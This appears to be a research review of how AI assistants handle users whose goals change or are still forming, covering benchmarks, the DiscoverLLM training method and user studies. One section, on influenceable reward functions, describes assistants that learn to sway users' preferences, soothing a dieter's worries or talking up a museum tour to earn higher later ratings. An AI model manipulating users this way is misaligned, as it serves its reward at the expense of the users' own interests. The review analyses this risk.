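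1. Two language models independently compare the request with the true goal and must agree on what is different.
2. A program checks the wording. Here, the 20-dollar limit must be absent and the other conditions must still be there.
3. The program follows the request literally to see whether the fault has the expected effect. Without the price limit, 25 purchases qualify instead of 14.

These checks rejected 31% of the shopping requests and nearly half of the others, and 2,543 remained.

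### Patience and unannounced changes

The standard simulated user starts with 10 points of patience. It loses 2 points for each question and 4 for each rejected solution, but none when the agent searches the shop. The agent can therefore ask five questions, or ask one question and have two solutions rejected, before it has to submit its best guess.

When the user's patience falls to a set level, their goal changes with a probability of 60%. A question from the agent can also trigger a change if it touches on something that differs between the current goal and a linked one. This happens with a probability of 20% for the standard user and 80% for one who relies heavily on other people's guidance. The question determines only the kind of change, and the program picks at random among the changes of that kind. For example, asking about colour may allow a substitution because one linked goal has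 grey instead of black, but the program may pick a substitution that changes the price limit instead.

Each change that a question triggers uses up one of the user's scheduled opportunities to change, so asking more questions can't raise the maximum number of changes. Questions also never trigger a pivot.

The user doesn't announce these changes, but later answers follow the new goal. Any change that is due also takes effect just before the program judges a solution, so the program may reject a purchase that matches everything the user has said, which makes some rejections unavoidable.

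### Buying hair extensions

In one shopping episode, the user wants a pack of eight 22-inch natural-hair extensions for under $120. In the opening request, the user mentions the length and the natural hair, but says only that the budget "has a good upper limit".

1. The agent searches the shop, opens a product made of real human hair and selects the 22-inch pack of eight.
2. It asks whether "natural hair" means uncoloured, and what the maximum budget is. The user wants uncoloured, natural black hair and can spend 120 dollars. Patience drops from 10 to 8.
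3. The question triggers a refinement. The user now also wants "quality materials", but doesn't say so.
4. The agent chooses jet black and tries to buy the product from a page where nothing is selected. The user complains that there are no product details, and patience drops to 4.
5. Before the next attempt, a scheduled change removes the conditions about natural hair and quality materials. Again, the user says nothing.
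6. The agent returns to the main product page and buys the extensions. The program accepts the purchase.

The agent succeeded without noticing either change. It opened a product before asking any questions, and later bought that product. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that an agent tracks its user's changing goals. Zhang, Chao and colleagues report a separate score for episodes in which a change altered the correct answer.

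### Results by method and model

The simplest agent with questions, which the paper bases on GATE, asks when it is unsure. A more elaborate one, Self-Evolving, keeps notes on what the user wants, checks solutions against them, and writes itself lessons about which kinds of question worked in earlier episodes. These are average scores out of 100 with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Setting and agent | Goals fixed | Goals can change | Correct answer changed |
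|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, no questions | 61.6 | 52.5 | 45.9 |
| Shop, asks when unsure | 62.5 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Shop, Self-Evolving | 62.7 | 58.0 | 53.3 |
| Retailer, no questions | 73.4 | 49.9 | 33.3 |
| Retailer, asks when unsure | 86.9 | 67.6 | 56.1 |
| Retailer, Self-Evolving | 86.4 | 71.4 | 60.5 |
| Airline, no questions | 56.9 | 46.6 | 28.7 |
| Airline, asks when unsure | 62.5 | 55.3 | 40.8 |
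| Airline, Self-Evolving | 63.1 | 59.5 | 36.8 |

Asking questions helped most in customer service. With fixed goals, the two agents that asked questions did about equally well, so Self-Evolving's extra mechanisms helped mainly when goals could change. Its lower score in the last row may be due to chance, since the airline results varied by 6 or 7 points between runs. Most of the other published methods scored close to the simple agent. One that tracks its uncertainties in a graph scored 45.6 in the shop, lower than the agent that asked no questions.

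With the retailer, agents often failed by completing the old task. Between 66% and 74% of the three agents' failures after a change would have been correct for the previous goal, compared with under 10% in the shop. An outdated stored preference can cause the same mistake, but here the information was only a few turns old.

Self-Evolving also improved on asking no questions with each of the other models:

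| Model | Shop, no questions | Shop, Self-Evolving | Retailer, no questions | Retailer, Self-Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 48.9 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 51.0 | 58.6 | 48.4 | 74.2 |
| Doubao-2.0-pro | 42.6 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 69.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 46.1 | 56.5 | 43.2 | 71.2 |

GPT-5.5 was the best model with the retailer but the worst in the shop, where it did better with the simple agent (50.8). With Self-Evolving, more of its questions were relevant (76% instead of 69%), but it obtained all the missing information in fewer episodes (13% instead of 20%).

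The user's behaviour mattered more than the choice of model. With the retailer, the simple agent scored 77.3 with users who relied on its guidance and 41.3 with users who avoided committing themselves.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues describe the results as "far from oracle performance", but they didn't test an agent with full information about the user's current goal. The scores with fixed goals are the nearest comparison, and even there the agent has to work out the goal from a distorted opening request. So it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from communication and how much from the difficulty of the tasks.

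### Sessions with real users

The researchers also looked for these problems in 16,596 sessions collected over ten weeks from a deployed agent platform, anonymised as ProdAgent. Each session had at least two user messages, because a correction can only be identified by comparing it with an earlier request. Two language models judged whether later messages repaired, revised or changed that request. Approvals, information the agent had requested and ordinary next steps did not count.

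Among the sessions on which both judges agreed, 23.7% had such a problem. Agents made more tool calls in these sessions and scored lower on quality.

This figure combines badly communicated requests with changed goals, so it doesn't show how often people changed their minds. The judges would probably also have counted someone who discovered what they wanted only on seeing the first result, because there was no category for users who began undecided. The paper doesn't report how many sessions the judges disagreed about.

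### Is the conversation just longer?

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, by Jihoon Tack, Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville, studies users who say when their goals change. The researchers start with a final request that has a known answer, then construct the turns that lead up to it. In those turns, the user may reveal details gradually, give a detail they later correct, or request a related task first. For example, someone might ask for a restaurant in New York, change that to Brooklyn, and then ask to book a table.

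With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school maths and from 80% to 71% on database queries. Task switches were the hardest kind of change. Two switches alone reduced its maths accuracy to 87.5%, while two corrections reduced it to 97.0%.

Conversations with more changes are also longer, which might itself cause errors. Tack and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.1 by repeating some messages without changing the goal:

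| Maths conversation | User turns | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 1 | 98.0% |
| One new detail, one correction, one switch | 4 | 87.0% |
| The same, plus three repeated messages | 7 | 87.5% |
| Two new details, two corrections, two switches | 7 | 82.0% |

The extra turns did no harm unless they brought further changes. Repetition could also have helped by reminding the model of the task, but Zhang, Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without repetition in *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026). They stated the final goal at the start and filled the remaining turns with neutral confirmations. The average score was 0.734 out of 1, compared with 0.778 for a single message and 0.469 for an equally long conversation with changes.

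*When Users Change Their Minds* also provides the full-information comparison missing from Drift-Bench++. In a version with more changes, one model scored 0.367. Telling it the exact final goal just before it answered raised its score to 0.549, closing less than half of the gap to its single-message score of 0.778. The old material in the conversation probably continued to interfere.

Training can help models handle changing goals. Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for fewer than 50 steps on maths conversations with changing goals, and rewarded correct final answers. Its accuracy on such conversations rose from 64.0% to 76.0%, and its single-message accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.0%. This was a small trial on scripted conversations, in which users introduce corrections with phrases like "Wait, I need to correct that". Part of the improvement may come from recognising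 these phrases, which would not help with Drift-Bench++'s silent users.

### Changed goals and unformed intentions

A traveller who wanted a restful weekend yesterday and wants museums today has changed their mind, but could have told the assistant what they wanted on either day. By Abbaschian's measure, their own entropy is close to zero both times, although the most probable meaning has changed. A traveller who is still choosing between the two has no answer to give yet. Asking "What would you like now?" is therefore enough only for the first traveller.

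Drift-Bench++ contains only the first kind of user, because every goal is a complete list of conditions that a program can check. It therefore tests whether an agent keeps up with a user's decisions, but cannot test whether the agent helps the user make them. *When Users Change Their Minds* likewise represents the user's intention as a finite set of separate goals.

The changes triggered by questions look most like an intention taking shape. The hair-extension buyer started to want quality materials after the agent's question, but the program picked this condition at random from goals it had prepared earlier. Zhang, Chao and colleagues used random selection so that an agent could not steer the user towards a particular goal. This also prevents an agent from helping the user make a better choice, however well it explains the options.

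The patience budget also suits people who know what they want. Rejected solutions use up twice as much of the budget as questions, to discourage agents from committing too early. But someone undecided may discover a requirement most quickly by rejecting a product, as people did when they criticised examples in Viappiani's search study.

People who don't yet know what they want may also rarely switch from one complete goal to another. Kim and colleagues found a genuine reversal of preference in only four of 75 writing conversations. Undecided users may more often mention an idea, consider it and drop it.

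Assistants also make mistakes when a user suggests a change and then rejects it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on scripted conversations of this kind, where the suggestion might be to buy two bags instead of four. Accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points compared with the same conversations without the suggestion. It fell by 5.6 points when the user accepted the change and by 4.4 when the user only clarified the same detail. Some of the loss therefore comes from extra discussion of any kind, but the new errors after a rejected suggestion often contained the rejected detail. An assistant planning a trip could, for example, include a museum that the user had considered and decided against.

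## DiscoverLLM: training a model to help users discover what they want

CollabLLM and STaR-GATE learned from simulated users who knew what they wanted from the first message. In DiscoverLLM, which Kim and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the simulated user starts with a vague idea and can't describe anything more specific until the assistant brings it up. Training rewards the assistant for each intention the user discovers, which encourages responses such as showing the undecided poster designer two sketches.

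### Animal, pet, cat

The simulated user's intentions form trees, with broad ones at the top and specific ones at the bottom. In the paper's example, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and an indoor setting. The user can discover an intention only after discovering the one above it.

Let *I*ₜ be the set of intentions the user has discovered by turn *t*, and *N*(*I*ₜ) the undiscovered ones directly below them. After the assistant's reply *r*ₜ, the set becomes

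*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ { *v* in *N*(*I*ₜ) : *r*ₜ engages *v* }.

A reply engages an intention if it asks about the intention directly or contains a draft that satisfies it. The user never loses a discovered intention, and can state only the intentions in *I*ₜ.

Suppose somebody wants a poem with an animal in it.

| What the assistant does | Newly discovered | Most specific thing the user can request |
|---|---|---|
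| Asks what kind of animal | Nothing | An animal |
| Writes a draft about a dog | Pet | A pet |
| Asks what type of pet | Nothing | A pet |
| Suggests a cat, a rabbit or a parrot | Cat | A cat |

The question "What type of pet?" fails because the user has not yet discovered the answer and can only reply with something like "maybe another type of pet?" The last message is also a question, but it works because it mentions a cat, and a draft about a cat would have worked too. If that draft were set in a kitchen, the user could discover the indoor setting at the same time, because the simulator follows each branch down until it reaches an intention that the reply missed.

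Each near miss also adds 0.25 to the user's progress towards an intention, and each intention has a random threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold for "cat" is 0.6. A dog and a rabbit add 0.5, which leaves 0.1 to go. A parrot in the next reply takes the total over the threshold, and the intention becomes "emerging", which means the user can hint at it but not state it. Crossing the threshold a second time completes the discovery. Kim and colleagues cite Slovic, among others, for the idea that people narrow down what they want by seeing what they don't want.

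### The reward

For a reply of *n* tokens, the reward is

*R* = ( |*I*ₜ₊₁| − |*I*ₜ| ) − min(λ · max(0, *n* − τ), 1),

where the first part is the number of newly discovered intentions and the second is a penalty for length. In most of the training, λ was 0.001 and τ was 250, so the first 250 tokens were free. A 450-token reply with three options that reveals one intention scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A short question that reveals nothing scores 0, and a 1,500-token draft that reveals two intentions scores 2 − 1 = 1.

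Because the penalty never exceeds 1, one more discovery always makes up for any extra length. The simulator also counts an intention as discovered if any one of the options matches it, however many others the user has to read. Four near misses in the same reply are enough to move an intention up a stage, whatever its threshold. The reward therefore favours long lists of options, and only the length penalty discourages them. In a test with Qwen, removing the penalty raised the average discovery score from 46.6 to 48.7 and lengthened the assistant's replies by just 2%, so the penalty did little to limit length at this setting.

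### Building the trees and training the models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 built the trees from finished works. For a story, for example, it listed the specific features, made the list more general in several steps, and arranged all the versions into trees. On average, each work yielded 27 intentions in five or six trees. Kim and colleagues asked 38 crowdworkers to check 314 pairs of neighbouring intentions. The workers judged that 86% of the pairs concerned the same aspect of the work, and that in 85% of those the lower intention was meaningfully more specific. About 73% of pairs therefore passed both checks. The researchers argue that the faulty pairs affect all assistants equally.

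DiscoverLLM used 500 works for each of three tasks: stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, news articles for technical writing, and, for the third, drawings in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. Gemini 3 Flash played the users. At each turn, GPT-4o-mini and a version of GPT-4.1 instructed to explore ideas with the user each wrote a reply, and the conversation continued from the one with the higher reward. Producing one five-turn conversation cost about 19 cents, including the tree.

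The researchers then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They trained them to imitate the better replies (imitation training), to make the better reply in each pair more probable than the worse one (preference training), or both in turn. They trained one version of Qwen further by directly rewarding the replies it generated.

### Results with simulated users

The tests used 100 other works per task. The discovery score is the share of intentions the user had discovered after five turns, with emerging ones counting half. It leaves out intentions that every assistant revealed or that none did, so it is useful for comparing these assistants but does not measure how much of a user's full tree they uncovered.

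| Starting model and task | Original or prompted model, whichever did better | CollabLLM | Best DiscoverLLM version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | about 38 | 37.3 | 42.4 |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.0 | 45.8 | 49.0 |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6 | 43.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, creative writing | 39.0 | – | 45.2 |
| Qwen, technical writing | 41.3 | – | 48.2 |
| Qwen, drawing | 47.0 | – | 48.9 |

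The gains range from nothing to about seven points. Llama did not improve on technical writing, where the trained version started behind the original and only caught up by the fifth turn, although it used 11% less text. The last column also favours the trained models because it reports the best of three or four versions. In drawing, Qwen scored 48.9 after imitation training alone, but adding preference training reduced this to 42.6, below the original model's score.

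CollabLLM did worse than the original Llama on all three tasks. Kim and colleagues explain that it mainly asked clarifying questions, which these users couldn't answer. Llama had the same problem when prompted to support discovery, but Qwen offered concrete options when given the same prompt. The simulator is designed to make open questions useless, so CollabLLM's low scores show that its training does not suit this kind of user, but we can't infer much from them about how it would do with people who can answer.

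The researchers also ran a test modelled on CollabLLM's, in which the simulated user has a finished article in mind. DiscoverLLM's documents were closer to the article than CollabLLM's (0.274 against 0.214, where 1 is identical). This suggests that learning to offer options did not make the model worse for users who already have a specific result in mind. But CollabLLM also scored lower than the original Llama (0.239), although it outscored Llama in the CollabLLM paper, so the two tests probably differ in some important way.

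More discovery did not always lead to a better result. At the end of each conversation, the assistant wrote a final version, and GPT-5.1 checked it against the most specific intentions. In creative writing, the Llama model with the highest discovery score satisfied 28.4% of them, while the one trained only by imitation satisfied 33.4%. No assistant reached 40% on any task for which the paper reports scores.

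The savings in length also depend on the comparison. For Qwen's drawings, the paper reports that DiscoverLLM used 40.4% fewer tokens than the original model, 2,360 instead of 3,960. The prompted model used 2,830 tokens and had the same discovery score as the original, so a good prompt accounted for most of the saving. Training reduced the length by a further 17%.

DiscoverLLM's 6–9% lead over the best alternative changed little when GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 played the users. It also held up when near misses counted three times as much. On five kinds of task outside the training data, a Llama version trained on creative writing scored 54.6 on average, compared with 48.8 for the prompted model. Scores improved on every kind except code for charts, including on travel plans. These tests used only ten works of each kind, and every simulated user still had a tree.

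### When to offer options and when to refine one

An assistant can get stuck by always offering options as easily as by never offering them. Once the user has discovered that they want a cat, suggesting more animals will not help, but a full draft about a cat might reveal that they want a tabby or an indoor scene. The assistant therefore has to alternate between exploring, by offering several options or asking questions, and committing to a single draft.

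Kim and colleagues had a language model label each reply in Qwen's creative-writing conversations as either a single draft or options or questions, then looked at every run of three replies. For the original model, 91% of the runs consisted entirely of single drafts. After imitation training, 43% consisted entirely of options or questions. The version with all three kinds of training had the most even mixture and the highest discovery score.

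In one conversation, the user asked for a story about a corporate fugitive who turns out to be the chief executive. Both the original Qwen and DiscoverLLM began with a draft, and the user replied that something about the setting and technology felt wrong. The original Qwen kept making small changes to the same story. DiscoverLLM offered three different directions, which helped the user discover that they wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology. It then included both in the next draft.

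The interactivity score, which a language model assigns as in CollabLLM's tests, does not capture this balance. In creative writing, Llama scored 92.3 out of 100 after imitation training alone and 32.9 when preference training was added, but the second version helped users discover more. So the paper's large gains in interactivity and its best discovery scores come partly from different versions of the model.

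### The study with 75 people

Kim and colleagues recruited 75 people through Prolific who all used AI at work at least once a week. Each wrote a story, poem or personal essay on a topic from a list, over at least eight turns with the original Qwen, the prompted Qwen or a DiscoverLLM version of Qwen. Unlike CollabLLM's participants, they did not have to plan the piece beforehand, so more of them may have started without a clear idea. The researchers did not measure how many started this way.

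On a ten-point scale, 84% of DiscoverLLM's users rated the interaction 7 or higher, compared with 78% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. The paper does not give the size of each group. If each had about 25 people, DiscoverLLM's lead would be one or two people over the original model and three over the prompted one. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between DiscoverLLM and the original model would run from about 16 points in the original model's favour to 28 points in DiscoverLLM's. The percentages are therefore compatible with either a real benefit or none.

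Average ratings of the finished pieces were also higher with DiscoverLLM. Participants took no longer with it than with the other assistants, and their times varied less. They were already more satisfied with DiscoverLLM by the third turn, while ratings of the other assistants improved later. This fits the simulated results, in which DiscoverLLM usually gained its lead early.

In their comments, participants described the original model as good at following commands, but "generic" and repetitive. One participant said the prompted model's options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own", though others felt the model wasted time before starting. Users of DiscoverLLM praised its suggestions and said it "anticipated what I was thinking", but some found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that it had deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust.

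The researchers also used these conversations to check the rule that users never lose an intention. A language model flagged possible reversals and the researchers read each one, so they would have missed any that the model overlooked. They confirmed four reversals in the 75 conversations, including a switch from free verse to rhyme. The rule therefore seems reasonable for a writing task that takes about 15 minutes. But this check doesn't show whether the intentions existed before the conversation, because an idea that a participant picked up from the assistant in the second turn could also last until the eighth.

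### A finished work comes first

The simulated user discovers its intentions gradually, but Claude wrote all of them down before the first message. A user whose tree ends in a tabby cat can only come to want a tabby cat, whatever the assistant suggests. A poem about a heron might delight a real person who had asked for "an animal", but for this user it would only be a near miss. The model that evaluates replies is instructed to count a question if it helps the user to "completely recall" an intention, which implies that the intention already exists.

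Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have no initial direction and may construct their intentions entirely through the conversation, which would give the assistant "greater influence over what intents form". They explain that their own assistant can only bring up possibilities that users "are already disposed toward". DiscoverLLM's users thus have something like Simonson's dormant preferences, as do the shoppers in *Beyond expert users*.

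The trees also represent all the features of a finished work as things its author wanted. The author of a Reddit story may have made the cat a tabby because the word sounded right in that sentence, and would have been just as happy with a black one. Claude can't tell from the text which details the author cared about, so the simulated user may insist on details that a real writer wouldn't care about.

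The participants' comments also can't show whether they discovered their intentions or constructed them, because someone who accepts a good suggestion may feel they had wanted it all along. As with the meeting scheduler, a better test would be to show different options to people with the same opening request and check whether they end up wanting similar pieces.

### When the assistant helps to form the preference

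In Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a formal model shows why construction makes it harder to choose a reward. The model resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but θ, which here covers a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, can change. If *s* is the state of the world and *a* the machine's action, both *s* and θ move on together with probability

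*T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).

Each θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, so a designer has to decide which version of the person judges the outcome.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant that learns to maximise her future satisfaction may soothe her worries about health because that is easier than continuing to encourage her. She ends up eating badly and is content with it, which would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

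Alice at least had a view at the start that the outcome could violate. An undecided user may not. Suppose the traveller who can't choose between rest and sightseeing asks for a plan, and the assistant could either present both weekends fairly or talk up a standard museum tour. These are invented ratings of the final plan out of 10:

| Who judges the plan | Both weekends presented fairly | Museum tour talked up |
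|---|---|---|
| The traveller before the conversation | 6 | 6 |
| The traveller afterwards | 7 | 9 |

The fair presentation makes the traveller more discerning and so a little harder to please, while the sales pitch leaves them wanting exactly what the assistant has to offer. A reward based on the later rating is therefore higher for the pitch, and the earlier rating does not penalise it. According to Carroll and colleagues, ordinary training on human ratings resembles using the later rating, because people judge a reply after it has affected them.

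DiscoverLLM's training avoids this incentive because each simulated user's tree is fixed. If a simulated traveller's tree ends at the beach, the assistant gets no reward for praising museums, however persuasively. This is an advantage of modelling discovery instead of construction. But it also means that the assistant has never trained with users it could sway, and no score would show if it swayed real ones. Further training on real users' satisfaction, or on simulated users who pick up new wishes from the assistant's suggestions, would bring the incentive back.

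Rewarding each reply separately offers some further protection, since the assistant can't learn to influence users through a plan whose benefit comes only many turns later. But Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon does not rule out influence that works immediately, such as clickbait. The choice and wording of three options can likewise influence a user within a single message.

Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how the person's θ would have changed if the assistant had done nothing. An assistant that helps someone make up their mind will almost always influence them in this sense, so banning influence would also rule out the help. Carroll and colleagues instead propose allowing influence only if every version of the person that could result would be at least as well off, by its own standards, as with no assistant. Showing the traveller two contrasting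 weekends might pass this test. The sales pitch would fail it if the version of the traveller who prefers the beach would have been better off without the assistant.

The test is so strict that in many of their examples the only way to pass is to do nothing. Each of the eight objectives they compare either permits influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are simple and assume that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences change. The choice is harder for real designers, who don't know this.

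Menus of options raise a further difficulty with undecided users. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. The poem's author might grow fond of the cat partly because they picked it from a list. Their satisfaction would be genuine, but it would not show that the cat was the best choice or that they had wanted one before. Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that designers should judge an assistant by how it changes people's preferences as well as by how well it satisfies them, for instance by whether people endorse the change on reflection. They do not test this proposal.

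Ram and colleagues found that systems that shape an intention together with the user seldom record who contributed what. Such a record would help because, for example, an assistant could note that the birthday in the poem was the user's idea and the cat was its own suggestion, so that the user could reconsider the cat without starting again.

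## Matching help to the user's stage of thinking

DiscoverLLM used rewards from conversations with simulated users to learn when to offer options and when to write a draft. In the position paper *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that an assistant should make this choice by judging how developed the user's thinking is. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores, then sleeps while it floods the room.

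Jo and colleagues argue that people usually work from the abstract to the concrete. An essay starts as a vague interest, then acquires an argument and an outline, and finally becomes sentences. If someone with only a vague interest asks an assistant for an essay, the assistant chooses the argument and structure for them and returns finished text. Jo and colleagues therefore think that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, should also study which decisions an assistant ought to leave to the user.

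### Three ways to decide too early

Jo and colleagues describe three failures, which can occur together:

- *Premature execution*: the assistant carries out a request before the user has worked out what they want.
- *False satisfaction*: the result feels like progress but works against the user's longer-term goals, as when a student hands in a solved problem set and has learned nothing.
- *Anchoring*: an early suggestion becomes the user's reference point, and they explore less than they would have done.

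Users contribute to these failures too. Working out what help they need takes effort, and people tend to prefer a quick result. They may also not know what else the assistant can do. A single text box encourages them to type a single command, and a subscription makes each extra prompt feel free.

Jo and colleagues mainly criticise machine-learning methods for treating intention as hidden but stable, so that enough questions or history will reveal it. Researchers in human-computer interaction more often assume that people form their intentions as they go, but their tools usually serve one kind of task. Jo and colleagues' criticism fits STaR-GATE and CollabLLM well, but it fits DiscoverLLM and CoShop only in part, because their simulated users' intentions are stable but not simply hidden.

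### Eleven test requests

To illustrate the problem, Jo and colleagues wrote eleven requests and gave them to CollabLLM and STaR-GATE. Three were about writing, three about maths, three about personal difficulties with studying and two about coding. They ran each request with and without some background about the user, and judged the replies themselves.

In one case, a first-year student wants the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a small matrix and is unsure of their own working. The background adds that the student doesn't understand why one subtracts λ along the diagonal. CollabLLM worked through the calculation both with and without this background, but never explained the subtraction. Without the background, STaR-GATE asked which aspects of the matrix the student found "most interesting". When asked to improve a paragraph from a children's story, STaR-GATE asked about the user's "background,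 preferences, interests, or social life". Jo and colleagues conclude that CollabLLM often starts the task too early, while STaR-GATE asks questions that delay useful help.

The transcripts are more mixed. Without background on the user, CollabLLM replied to six of the eleven requests with questions instead of a solution. In the three cases about studying, it did worse when it had this background. When told that the user was a doctoral student with depression, it no longer asked what was wrong and instead listed study techniques. If this holds up, giving a model more information about a user can make it offer solutions sooner.

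The comparison is unreliable. In those same three cases, STaR-GATE's replies labelled "without background" mention computer science or a PhD, details that appear only in the background. CollabLLM's reply to one coding request has the same problem. Either the background leaked into these runs or somebody mixed up the labels.

A few examples like these can show that a failure happens and what it looks like, but not how often it happens, especially when the people who proposed the theory also chose the requests and judged the replies. No users took part, so nobody knows whether users would have preferred the replies that Jo and colleagues describe as ideal. The paper prints only one reply per run, although STaR-GATE was trained to ask up to three questions before answering. Both models are small and older than current assistants.

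### Working out the stage

Jo and colleagues propose a routing system that would work as follows:

1. Identify the kind of task and its usual stages. For an essay, these might be finding an argument, outlining, drafting and revising. Experts could define the stages, or a language model could propose them.
2. Estimate the user's current stage from what they have already produced, how hesitant the request sounds and what earlier messages have settled.
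3. Choose an action that suits the stage, and a form to present it in. Someone looking for an argument might see several side by side, while someone with an outline might get a full draft.
4. Estimate the stage again after the user responds, or ask what they would like to work on next.

The assistant would display its estimate, and the user could correct it or go back. When the estimate is uncertain, the assistant has to decide whether to find out more before acting. Jo and colleagues want it to minimise

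E[*M*(*y*)] + λ*C*,

where *M*(*y*) is the cost of giving an unsuitable reply *y*, *C* is the cost of gathering more context, such as the user's impatience, and λ sets how much that second cost counts.

Suppose a student types "Write me an essay about banning cars from city centres." They may still be looking for an argument, or they may already have one but not have mentioned it. The assistant could write a draft, show three contrasting arguments, or ask "Do you already know what you want to argue?" In this invented example, writing a draft has a penalty of 10 if the student is undecided, because it takes the main decision away from them. Showing three arguments has a penalty of 3 if the student has already decided. Asking the question has a penalty of 1 either way, and the student answers it truthfully.

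| What the assistant has seen | Chance the student is undecided | Cost of a draft | Cost of three arguments | Cost of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request, plus "no idea where to start" | 70% | 7.0 | **0.9** | 1.0 |
| The request alone | 50% | 5.0 | 1.5 | **1.0** |
| The request and a detailed outline | 5% | **0.5** | 2.9 | 1.0 |

The best action, in bold, changes with the evidence. If the student chooses to argue for a ban with exceptions for deliveries and disabled drivers, the assistant writes an outline, then the full text once the student is happy with the outline.

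An advantage of asking students about the stage of their thinking rather than its content is that undecided students can answer. They only have to know that they have not decided, whereas they could not yet answer "What is your argument?"

However, the calculation depends on the figure of 10, and nobody knows the real value. If the essay were a throwaway text and the penalty for a premature draft were only 1, the assistant should write the draft in all three cases. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant weighs a similar trade-off, but it considers only how well the result fits a fixed intention. Here *M* must also include harm to the user's thinking, which is much harder to measure.

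### Measuring the harm

Jo and colleagues suggest a measure for each failure. For anchoring, they add up how similar the final text is to each of the assistant's replies:

Σ *w*ₜ · sim(*z*, *y*ₜ),

where *z* is the final text, *y*ₜ the reply at turn *t* and *w*ₜ the weight of that turn. A program can calculate this from a transcript. But a user who knew what they wanted and got it in the first draft would appear heavily anchored, because the final text would be identical to the assistant's reply.

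The measure of premature execution is

Σ *e*ₜ · (1 − *c*ₜ) · *B*ₜ,

where *e*ₜ is how firmly the assistant commits to one result, *c*ₜ is how clear the user is about what they want, and *B*ₜ is the revision that follows. The first two run from 0 to 1. If the assistant commits fully, the user's clarity is 0.2 and five rounds of revision follow, the score is 4. With a clarity of 0.9, it is 0.5. A user who accepts the draft unchanged produces a score of zero, even if they would have chosen something else after more thought, so the measure misses some of the cases that matter most.

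Clarity is also hard to observe. Researchers could ask users to rate it during a study, but ordinary chat records contain no such ratings. Jo and colleagues suggest estimating it from the wording of the request, such as how specific or hesitant it is. By that measure, a decided user who types very little could look the same as an undecided one.

False satisfaction is the drop in a user's rating between the end of the conversation and some later date:

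max(*s*ₑₙ𝒹 − *s*ₗₐₜₑᵣ, 0).

The score is the difference between the two ratings, so someone who gives an essay 9 out of 10 on the day and 6 a month later scores 3. Calculating it requires researchers to find the same people again, and Jo and colleagues acknowledge that such data rarely exist. A rating may also fall for another reason, such as a poor mark for the essay, and users who never learn what they missed may stay satisfied.

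### A partial test with writers

Nobody has tested the full routing proposal. Jo and colleagues did not build it, and the closest experiment covers only one kind of task. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that estimates which of six processes a writer is engaged in, such as generating ideas, organising them or revising. It bases the estimate on the text and on behaviour such as typing speed, deletions and cursor movements. It then selects up to three of 14 kinds of help, from plot ideas to error checking.

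The participants were 21 engineers at a technology company, most of them new to writing stories. Eleven wrote one story with the tool's automatic help and another with an ordinary chat assistant. They felt better able to express themselves with the automatic help, and their workload was about the same with both. The other ten compared two versions of the tool, one of which ignored their typing behaviour. They opened 20.5% of the suggestions in their text when the tool took this behaviour into account and 7.4% when it did not. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and opening a suggestion doesn't mean it helped.

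The tool's timing was a problem because it offered help after a fixed 20 seconds without typing. In an earlier study by the same researchers, writers who were stuck on setting goals had typically paused for 76 seconds before they reported it, compared with 12 seconds for those stuck on evaluating their text. The fixed limit may therefore interrupt people who are still deciding what to write and help others too late. One participant found the automatic help "meddlesome" but liked knowing that the tool was working in the background.

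### Showing the choices instead of asking

An interface can also show users which decisions are still open, without estimating their stage of thinking. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried this with pages that an AI model generates for a particular task, such as planning an event. They first showed ten people finished pages and asked them what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes, but several said that a polished page made them less inclined to think of any.

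The researchers' prototype therefore marks choices the model made that the user had not requested. A mark may suggest a calendar instead of a list, or highlight a weekly budget the model assumed. The prototype can also show a rough sketch before it builds the page. Twelve people used it for three tasks each and acted on 139 of 330 marks (42%). They found the marks they ignored almost as useful as the ones they used, sometimes because seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked what they had.

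Participants also said that 63% of the 169 preferences they rated arose from "seeing the mark" and that the rest were "already on your mind". Few studies of AI assistants ask users this directly. The answers suggest that a questionnaire at the start would have missed most of these preferences. They don't show that the marks created the preferences, since Simonson's dormant preferences would surface in the same way. When participants expressed a preference through a mark, they picked one of the offered alternatives 79% of the time, so the model's choice of alternatives may have mattered a good deal. The study had no comparison group without marks and did not test whether the finished pages worked better.

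Participants were more consistent in how they liked to be asked than in what they chose. Those who welcomed the marks in their first two sessions tended to welcome them in the third, but their layout choices showed no sign of carrying over from one session to the next. This evidence is weak, because the researchers found only six pairs of layout choices similar enough to compare, but it fits the idea that an assistant could learn a user's working habits without assuming what they will want next.

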